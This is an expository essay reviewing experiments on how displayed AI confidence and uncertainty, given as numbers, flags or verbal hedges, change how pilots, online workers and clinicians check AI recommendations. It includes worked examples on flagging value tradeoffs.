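For factual predictions, calibration means that advice given with 75% confidence is right about 75% of the time. Confidence in a choice between survival and quality of life can't be tested this way if people disagree about which choice is right, though some related claims can still be tested.

The most modest claim about an uncertainty display is that it describes the system accurately. If a screen gives 0.6 as the survival weight at which the recommendation switches, then moving that weight from 0.59 to 0.61 should change the recommendation. Anyone can check this for an explicit weighted sum. For a language model, an experimenter could state different priorities in the prompt and see whether the recommendation changes where the display predicts. A display could pass this test even if the system's values were bad.

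A more ambitious standard is for the display's percentages to match a population's choices. A display that reports 75% support for A would be calibrated if about 75% of some named group, such as kidney patients or transplant doctors, chose A after considering the case. Dickerson and colleagues tested something close to this by training four small open models on decisions from 132 people, who could choose a patient or flip a coin. Training made the models better at predicting people's decisions and much more likely to express indecision. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. Even a perfect match would only describe what the group thinks, and someone would still have to justify choosing that group.

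Calibration could also be measured against reviewers' considered judgement. By this standard, reviewers who weigh the objectives for themselves should disagree with the recommendation most often in the cases the display marks as close calls. This standard is the most relevant to rubber-stamping, but testing it requires reviewers who have done that weighing. Their judgements will also be somewhat unstable. If transplant doctors changed their answers as often as the laypeople in the kidney survey did, no display could predict their decisions perfectly.

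Measuring stability instead of any of these requires no outside standard, but developers can increase stability without improving a model's judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to produce moral arguments that the model itself rated highly. On ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that changed when the options appeared in reverse order fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A screen that used stability under reordering to measure certainty would have presented the model as more trustworthy after training.

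## How a displayed confidence level changes what reviewers check

A typical confidence display shows, next to the AI's answer, how often the AI is right about similar cases. If this figure varies from case to case, reviewers can put less effort into cases marked as safe and more into cases marked as doubtful. Decisions improve only if the cases marked as safe contain few errors and reviewers can do better than the AI on the doubtful ones.

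### Where the errors end up

Recall the reviewer for whom checking an AI that is wrong 2% of the time isn't worth the effort, even though checks find 80% of errors. Now suppose the screen flags 7.7% of the cases, and the AI is wrong in 20% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%. If a missed error harms the patient by 5,000 units, as before, 1,000 cases look like this:

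| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 77 | 923 |
| Errors by the AI | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| Value of a check to the reviewer | 8 units | 0.2 units |
| Value of a check to the patient | 800 units | 20 units |
| Cost of a check | 5 units | 5 units |

Checking is now worth the reviewer's effort, but only in the 77 flagged cases. These contain about 77% of the 20 errors, and the reviewer catches about 12 by checking them. Without the flags, the same reviewer would have caught none. The reviewer still rubber-stamps the other 923 cases, so decisions can improve even when rubber-stamping remains common.

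The other 23% of the errors are in unflagged cases, which now look safe. A conscientious reviewer who used to check all 1,000 cases would have caught 16 errors. If that reviewer responds to the flags by checking only the flagged cases, the number falls to 12. A reviewer who used to check a random 77% of cases would catch about as many errors as before, and anyone who checked more than that will miss more errors with the flags. The reviewer is also skipping checks that the patient would want, because a check on an unflagged case is worth 20 units to the patient, against a burden of only 5.

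So the same display can help a careless reviewer and make a careful one worse. This calculation assumes that the flags are accurate, people who check can recognise an error, and reviewers respond to flags as the effort rule predicts. Experiments have tested the last two assumptions, with mixed results.

### What pilots stopped checking

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a decision aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft in flight. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence.

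Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. The reversals are the most relevant result, because a pilot who abandons a failing response must still be comparing it with what the aircraft is doing. This is some of the best evidence that displayed confidence can improve professionals' performance. But the pilots got rapid feedback from the aircraft and could change their response, whereas many reviewers approve a recommendation once and never learn how it turned out.

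A NASA experiment from about 2016 recorded how pilots checked an automated planner's recommendations. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of flight experience, play a ground operator who must divert six aircraft to alternative airports under time pressure. The planner recommended an airport and a runway for each aircraft.

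Each pilot worked through six scenarios, two with each of three displays. The basic display gave the recommendation and details such as the runway's length and distance. A second added the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, and a third added the planner's reasons as well. With all three, pilots could open the information the planner had used. In each scenario, three aircraft were low-risk, with a success probability of 80% to 100% for the recommended runway, and three were high-risk, with a probability of 40% to 65%.

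The researchers counted a recommendation as verified if the pilot opened the weather broadcast or the approach charts behind it. They counted alternatives as explored if the pilot asked about any other airport.

| | No probability shown | Probability shown, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, low-risk aircraft | 62% | 28–34% |
| Verified, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored alternatives, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
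| Explored alternatives, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

Without the probability on screen, pilots checked low-risk and high-risk aircraft about equally often, so they do not seem to have worked out which landings were risky. When they could see it, they explored alternatives for low-risk aircraft half as often, as the effort rule predicts. The rule fits high-risk aircraft less well, because pilots explored alternatives about as often as before instead of more often, and they verified less even though the screen showed a roughly even chance of a failed first attempt. The display mostly reduced checking instead of shifting it to the high-risk aircraft.

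Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the planner's estimate of the risk but doubted that it had found the best airport. That would explain why they kept looking for alternatives but didn't verify the estimate. Showing the planner's reasons made no real difference to either kind of checking, although pilots rated their trust highest when they could see those reasons.

Pilots landed at the recommended runway in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the display and the risk. The paper's abstract links more transparency to more agreement, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Pilots agreed significantly less often when the risk was high. With only 12 pilots, several of whom agreed every time, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the display.

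A bigger limitation is that the planner always offered the best option it could find by its own risk calculation. The experiment had no seeded cases in which a check would have revealed a better runway. It therefore shows that pilots checked less when they could see a probability, but not whether they would have missed any errors as a result. If the planner was as good as it seemed, skipping the checks may have been a sensible way to save time.

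### Less work on confident answers

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured both effort and errors in a much larger experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web before answering and earned 35 cents for each right answer. The screen showed the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, then a leading model. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

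Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Some of that difference could simply mean that confident cases are easier. A second experiment, in September 2024, helps to rule this out, because about 2,000 new participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The table gives the change in effort when they could see the probability:

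| AI's probability that the statement is true | Time per statement | Share of statements for which people reported using an outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points |

People spent about 48 seconds on average on a statement shown without the probability, so these reductions are modest. But they are lopsided in the same way as the pilots' behaviour. People did less work where the AI was confident and did not compensate by doing more where it was unsure.

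The lost effort did little harm. Accuracy rose from 68.9% without the AI's probability to 72.3% with it, because the information improved accuracy more than the lost effort reduced it. The participants' main mistake was giving the AI too little weight, the opposite of rubber-stamping. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in what they had found themselves, rather than to distrust of the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, though, people improved on it and were right 62% of the time.

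The researchers therefore tested a design in which the AI judges the statements it is confident about and people judge the uncertain ones. It was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who judged every statement while seeing the AI's probability. Hiding the probability from the people who judged the uncertain statements made no detectable difference, with accuracy at 74.7%. The AI's confidence was useful for choosing which statements people should judge, but showing it to them added almost nothing.

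The precision of the display also made little difference. When people judged every statement, accuracy was 72.5% with three levels of probability and 72.3% with exact figures.

The 2026 revision also estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, which classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best design would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. If people judged every statement with Sol's probabilities in view, accuracy would fall to about 83% because they would overrule the model too often. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024, and they may well have become more willing to defer since then.

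Automating the confident cases would be a poor way to handle value tradeoffs, though it makes sense for fact-checking, where confidence is a guide to accuracy. If a language model always favours the younger kidney patient, automating its consistent recommendations would put that rule into effect without anyone having considered it.

### When trust tracks confidence but decisions don't improve

For a flag to improve decisions, the reviewer has to know something useful about the flagged cases. Let c be the probability that the AI is right about a case, and h(c) the probability that a reviewer working alone would be right about cases of that kind. Replacing the AI's answer with the reviewer's own improves accuracy only when

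h(c) > c.

In the example with 77 flagged cases, the AI is right 80% of the time and makes about 15 errors. If a reviewer who would be right 65% of the time responded to the flags by ignoring the AI and relying on personal judgement, there would be about 27 errors. The earlier calculation left out this effect because it assumed that checks reveal errors without creating new ones.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that this condition can fail at every level of confidence. They showed 72 online workers 40 profiles each from a 1994 US census dataset, with details such as age, occupation and education. Participants first predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, then decided whether to use the AI's prediction instead. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar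 people.

Without the confidence figure, participants chose the AI's prediction about equally often whether the AI was nearly certain or close to a coin flip. With the figure, they relied on the AI much more when its confidence was above 80%. Below that level the figure made little difference, although people seemed to rely on the AI slightly less when its confidence was under 60%. Trust shifted in the right direction, but the final decisions were no more accurate.

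This is because people and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the AI was confident, most participants had already reached the same answer, so switching could correct few mistakes. When it was unsure, participants were even more likely than the AI to be wrong, so keeping their own answers did not help.

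People should, in principle, do better when they have information the AI lacks. For half of the participants, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used a version of the AI that ignored marital status, and told them so. This made no significant difference to the final accuracy. The test was weak, because the AI was almost as accurate without marital status (83% versus 84%), so the participants' extra knowledge could add little. Each of the eight conditions also had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed small improvements.

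Other experiments have found small gains in accuracy, but these may come from following the AI more closely rather than checking its answers. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people recruited online to identify plants and animals in 32 images. Everyone first answered alone and then saw a ranked list of possible labels from an AI. Those who also saw a probability for each label were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking.

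Both groups spent an average of 10 seconds per image on their second answer, so the probabilities don't appear to have led to longer inspection. The gain was somewhat larger for plants, which participants knew less about, than for animals. Participants did better by moving closer to the AI's answers. The AI's top label was right for 59% of the images, so someone who always accepted it would still have outperformed both groups.

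Whether people should follow the AI more closely depends on how good it is. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 online workers each sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They answered alone, saw advice from one of three image classifiers, and then answered again. Some saw only the classifier's top choice, and others saw its confidence in every category as shades of green.

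| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a right final answer | Effect on the odds of switching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as good as people | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

With the best classifier, participants switched less often and still became more accurate, which suggests the display helped them decide when to keep their own answers. They switched more often and did worse with the worst classifier, but its confidence scores were also the least reliable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a weak AI from that of misleading scores. The display also showed confidence in all 16 categories, so some of its influence may have come from revealing alternatives participants hadn't considered.

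### Confidence in the dermatology clinic

Doctors have more expertise than online workers to apply to a doubtful case, so a flag should help them more. The most extensive evidence comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) had 302 people from 41 countries diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with help from image-recognition software. More than half were board-certified dermatologists.

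Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the software gave a probability for each of seven possible diagnoses. It did not improve when the same software gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant. Participants had to name a specific diagnosis, and the probability of malignancy did little to narrow the options. An accurate confidence display can therefore fail to help reviewers if it addresses a different question from the one they have to answer.

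The probabilities influenced when people changed their diagnoses. They were more likely to switch when the software gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the software's top one, the software had usually ranked theirs second or third. Their own confidence also mattered, as they changed 37.5% of the diagnoses they were unsure about but only 14.7% of the ones they felt confident in.

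This seems a sensible way to combine two opinions, but it doesn't necessarily involve checking. Participants took an average of 4.6 seconds to answer with the probabilities, compared with 5.6 seconds alone, which left little time to re-examine the image. When the researchers altered the probabilities for 155 participants so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest, a median accuracy gain of 9.5 percentage points became a median loss of 6.3. Experts lost accuracy too. No participants saw the software's top diagnosis without a probability, so the study doesn't show how much of the original gain came from displaying confidence and how much from the advice itself.

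Newer software has produced a similar result. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed the same seven kinds of lesion with and without probabilities from a model called PanDerm. The probabilities raised their accuracy from 69% to 80%, and the least skilled gained the most. But PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, so the clinicians did not detectably improve on its answers. It is hard to tell from these figures whether they were reviewing the model's work or mostly adopting it.

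Showing doctors an AI's confidence doesn't reliably stop them from adopting its wrong answers. Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, had 12 dermatologists distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 1,200 images. AI support raised their accuracy from 65.0% to 73.6%. But when a dermatologist had been right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time. The dermatologists had seen the AI's confidence score, although it was uncalibrated and tended to be too high.

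Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, corrected the AI's confidence scores and then turned them into words. Between July and December 2022, 116 clinicians diagnosed the same small sets of images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw which features of the lesion led to the diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" of them.

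Clinicians barely reacted to the difference in wording. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their own confidence at 7.82 when the AI was certain and 7.69 when it was not. Their trust in the AI's diagnosis was almost the same, at 6.95 and 6.96. Accuracy was 72.3% in the second round and 73.2% in the third, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, which was also not statistically significant and gives no sign of better checking.

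The response may have been weak because "some evidence" is a mild phrase, which a busy clinician could read as support for the diagnosis rather than as a warning. The clinicians also saw the phrase alongside detailed explanations, which increased their trust overall and may have outweighed the doubt it expressed. The study can't separate these influences, and it did not report whether clinicians looked at the uncertain images more carefully. It does suggest that developers shouldn't expect much from a verbal label if reviewers have to infer from it that the AI might be wrong.

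### Flagging close calls about values

Deciding whether to remove a suspicious lesion or monitor it involves values as well as facts. Tschandl and colleagues showed dermatologists the software's probabilities and asked them to reconsider real decisions about such lesions. For lesions that were benign, the dermatologists switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions. The probabilities can help a doctor who has overestimated the chance of cancer, but they can't settle a disagreement about how large a chance justifies surgery.

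A display for that kind of disagreement could flag cases in which a small change in the weights would reverse the recommendation. For example, software might give survival a weight of 0.65 and quality of life 0.35, and flag every case in which the recommendation would reverse at a survival weight between 0.60 and 0.70. A reviewer who would give survival a weight of 0.60 disagrees with the software only when the reversal occurs between 0.60 and 0.65. The display flags all of those cases, so this reviewer could safely approve the others without weighing the objectives again.

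A reviewer whose own weight is 0.45 disagrees with the software whenever the switching weight is between 0.45 and 0.65, but the flags cover only the top quarter of that range. If switching weights are spread evenly, 75% of the disagreements are in unflagged cases. The flags would make this reviewer's approvals less thoughtful where the software's values differ most from their own. The software could widen its range to include 0.45, but it would then flag many more cases, and reviewers with limited time would have less reason to give any one of them special attention.

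Value flags have one advantage over factual ones. People knew too little to correct the AI's income predictions when it was unsure, so the predictions did not improve. A doctor who sees that a recommendation depends on how much a patient cares about quality of life can ask the patient, and may get information the software never had. But the conversation takes time, and a self-interested reviewer has little reason to spend it.

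The NASA planner shows how much a single probability can leave out. It considered factors as different as crosswinds, weather along the route and the number of people living under the approach path, but its display summarized the prospects as a chance of landing on the first attempt. Two experts who tried the scenarios before the experiment wanted to change the planner's weights for factors such as crosswinds, approach weather and airport facilities to suit their preferences or the situation. In interviews after the experiment, the 12 pilots said that distance and whether the airport had services for their airline mattered a great deal in an emergency. Pilots could not adjust the weights, so those with different priorities had to look up alternative airports one at a time.

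## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong or misread

A confidence display can mislead reviewers if the AI is poorly calibrated, so that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Anyone who knows how past cases turned out can measure calibration by grouping the cases by stated confidence and counting the right answers in each group. Here are the results for three imaginary AIs:

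| Stated confidence | Calibrated AI is right | Overconfident AI is right | Underconfident AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 65% | 92% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 99% |

The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. If the groups are the same size, it is about 13 percentage points for the overconfident AI.

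Calibration alone doesn't make a display useful. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its display doesn't help reviewers decide which recommendations to check.

For the reviewer in the earlier example, a check is worth the effort only if the chance of error is above 12.5%, so this reviewer approves without checking when the display shows 90% confidence. If the AI is right only 75% of the time in such cases, each skipped check would have saved the reviewer 10 units of trouble on average, twice the effort the check would have taken.

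Underconfidence leads reviewers to reject good advice. Suppose the display shows 70% confidence for advice that is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer alone would be right 80% of the time. A reviewer who believes the display would reasonably rely on their own judgement, doubling the error rate from 10% to 20%.

### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested both problems on 184 members of the public. Each participant tried 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. A label described the AI's confidence as high, medium or low. On eight puzzles, the label was high for correct advice or low for wrong advice. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five it was medium.

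Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with suitable labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. The paper's abstract gives these as +20% and +2%, but they are differences in the share of correct answers.

Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the two sets being compared may have differed in difficulty. The good labels also separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones much more cleanly than a real calibrated AI does, so ordinary calibration would probably help less.

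Participants did follow the confidence labels. Those who started with a wrong answer usually switched to the AI's right advice if it was labeled high confidence and usually ignored it if it was labeled low confidence. Those who started with the right answer mostly kept it, but gave it up more often when wrong advice was labeled high confidence. In a pilot, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so participants had few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to correct. Showing low confidence in right advice may therefore well have done more damage than showing high confidence in wrong advice.

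Participants also rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Their ratings depended much less on whether the confidence was justified (2.21 against 2.09).

### Whether people notice, and whether telling them helps

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a subtler error. In their first experiment, 126 people recruited online judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

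After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those who saw the underconfident AI and 26% of those who saw the overconfident one answered correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. Most participants thought the AI's confidence was about right.

In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told each group which kind of AI it had and gave feedback on every practice photograph. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly. Both experiments then continued with 30 photographs without feedback:

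| AI's average confidence | Adopted advice, not told | Adopted advice, told | Accuracy gain, not told | Accuracy gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without a warning, people whose AI's confidence was off by ten points gained about 40% to 45% less from its advice. Warning them hardly helped, because people with the overconfident AI became much less willing to follow it, which reduced overreliance but also led them to reject more right answers. People with the underconfident AI had good reason to follow it more after the warning, but they did so only slightly, and the increase could easily be due to chance.

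Both groups trusted the AI's answers less than people who had not been warned, although the answers were just as accurate. People seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the AI was generally poor. The wording may have contributed in the overconfident group, because the researchers' example, an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, had a gap twice as large as the real one.

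Correcting the displayed confidence is better than adding a general warning about overconfidence. A developer who knows that a stated 80% really means 70% can display 70%.

Some evidence suggests that overstating confidence can help. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, inflated the confidence shown with advice on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. The advice averaged other people's answers, as a stand-in for an AI. Inflating its confidence improved people's final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up with 50 British participants per task, the gain was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for city photographs.

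The advice in these tasks was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people working alone in earlier tests were right 64% to 73% of the time, so pushing people towards the advice mostly pushed them towards right answers. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the AI was only slightly better than unaided people, who were right 65% of the time, so deferring to it more could do little to improve accuracy.

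Inflated confidence would be a bad tool for review even where it raises average accuracy. It works by making people defer, and organisations employ reviewers to catch cases where deferring is a mistake. Vodrahalli and colleagues say their methods are not suitable for practical use.

### Learning to correct for a miscalibrated AI

People can learn to correct for miscalibration if they quickly find out when the AI was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

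| AI's confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

People compensated almost fully for confidence that was too high or too low. The reversed scale was much harder to learn. By the later trials, 44% of the people who saw it had still not learned it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

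Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w · log[c/(1 − c)],

where b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, the person adjusts both in response to the prediction error g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is zero and only b matters. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so people went from expecting the AI to be right 65% of the time at that level to expecting 13%.

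This success is compatible with the failure in the photograph experiments. Participants there got feedback on only ten photographs, and people with the overconfident AI in the dots task were still close to guessing over their first ten trials. The dots task was also unusually easy to learn. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone.

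Few reviewers get prompt feedback on 50 pieces of AI advice. A hiring manager rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have performed, and a radiologist who dismisses a marked spot may hear nothing more about it for years. Li and Steyvers caution that learning would probably be harder with delayed or missing feedback.

Overconfidence is harder for a reviewer to notice when the AI is highly accurate, because errors are rare. If a display shows 99% confidence but the AI is right only 97% of the time, the AI makes three times as many errors as the display implies. Yet a reviewer who learned the outcomes of 50 such cases would have a 22% chance of seeing no errors. An organisation that pools outcomes from all its reviewers could detect the overconfidence much sooner and correct the display for everyone.

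### When the doubt is in words

Language models often express doubt with a phrase instead of a number. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 experiment in which 404 online workers in the US answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

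| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with general hedges | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges clearly improved on unhedged answers. They also seem to have prompted some checking. People in that group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, which is some of the more direct evidence that expressing doubt can make people check.

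Random hedges helped because people accepted the AI's answers so readily that almost any reason for caution improved their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the group that never saw hedges was right only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI.

Random hedges could do more harm than good with a more accurate AI. In the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If those effects held elsewhere, random hedges would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. For an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, hedging every answer would lower accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. An accurate AI's hedges therefore need to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

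Newer work suggests that models are not good at conveying their confidence through hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged the results for each hedge. Ideally, "I think" would indicate the same confidence on every set of questions. For GPT-5, averages from one set missed its confidence on other sets by 26 percentage points, compared with 11 points on new questions from the same set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, at 12 and 8 points, but its hedges all indicated nearly the same confidence, so readers could learn little from which one it used. A reviewer who has learned how much confidence "probably" indicates on one kind of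 question may have to relearn it for another.

Emphatic wording is unreliable too. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded with near-certainty, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Bilingual participants were also more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. Rathi and colleagues point out that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so leaving out any expression of confidence also affects how much they rely on an answer.

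*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations from a language model increased their confidence in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The reliability of confident wording also varies by model. In tests by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded with near-certainty, while two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, were wrong in 39% and 49% of theirs. Reviewers who have learned how much to trust one model's wording could therefore trust its replacement far too much or too little.

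### Trust and accuracy in the clinic

Asking doctors to think about how far they trust an AI doesn't necessarily help them judge it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases in August and September 2023. Each case came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the right one in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

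Those ten diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They believed the AI's list contained the right diagnosis 87% of the time when it did, and 64% of the time when it didn't. The question made them say whether they trusted each list, but the AI gave no sign of which lists were doubtful.

The physicians were more accurate on cases where they judged the list correctly (54.5%) than on cases where they misjudged it (20.8%). That doesn't show that better trust calibration would improve diagnosis, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list. With only 20 physicians, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

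In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians assessed software that outlines infected areas on MRI scans of the spine. Each physician assessed 30 cases, half of them with a coloured map showing where the software was uncertain.

| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
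| Rated quality of the outline, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

The faster review may have been better, if physicians used the map to find faults quickly, or worse, if the map merely reassured them. The experiment can't show which happened because it didn't measure whether physicians found the errors in the outlines. Duan and colleagues report that the map flagged the faulty area in four of five obvious failures, but this doesn't show whether physicians caught them.

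Higher average trust was not obviously an improvement, because the researchers had deliberately drawn a third of the cases from the software's poorer outlines. A useful map should make physicians trust the good outlines more and the bad ones less, and we can't tell from an average whether this happened. Another concern is that trust rose most among residents, the least experienced group, although with only three physicians at each level this could reflect individual differences.

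The map's scale is also easy to misread. In the most uncertain third of the test cases, the average uncertainty was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the software misclassified only 18.4% of the pixels. A physician who took 0.79 to mean a 79% chance of error would be far too suspicious. The scale was still useful for ranking cases, since the software misclassified just 2.1% of the pixels in the least uncertain third.

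AI can also make doctors more confident without changing their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who saw the AI's output changed their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2% of mammogram readings but changed their classification in only 9.7%. The study had no group that read the images twice without the AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from a second look.

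Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one in only 139 of 1,384 cases. For reviewers like these, a display that increases trust could improve decisions. An organisation needs to know whether its reviewers trust the AI too much or too little before it can tell whether more trust is a good result.

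### When the doubtful number is a weight

Outcomes alone can't show that a weight is wrong, though with enough cases they can show that the confidence in a factual prediction was wrong. The software that gives survival a weight of 0.65 therefore recommends treatment A over treatment B, predicting that A will add two years of life and lower quality of life by a certain amount. The hospital could follow 10,000 such patients, find that both predictions were exactly right for every one, and still not know whether 0.65 was the right weight.

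Outcome data can correct part of a value display, because the switching weight depends on the scores. If follow-up showed that A's survival score should have been 0.75 instead of 0.8, the switching weight would rise from 0.6 to about 0.67. That is above the weight of 0.65 used by the software, so it should recommend B. This would correct a factual mistake, but the choice of 0.65 would be as debatable as before.

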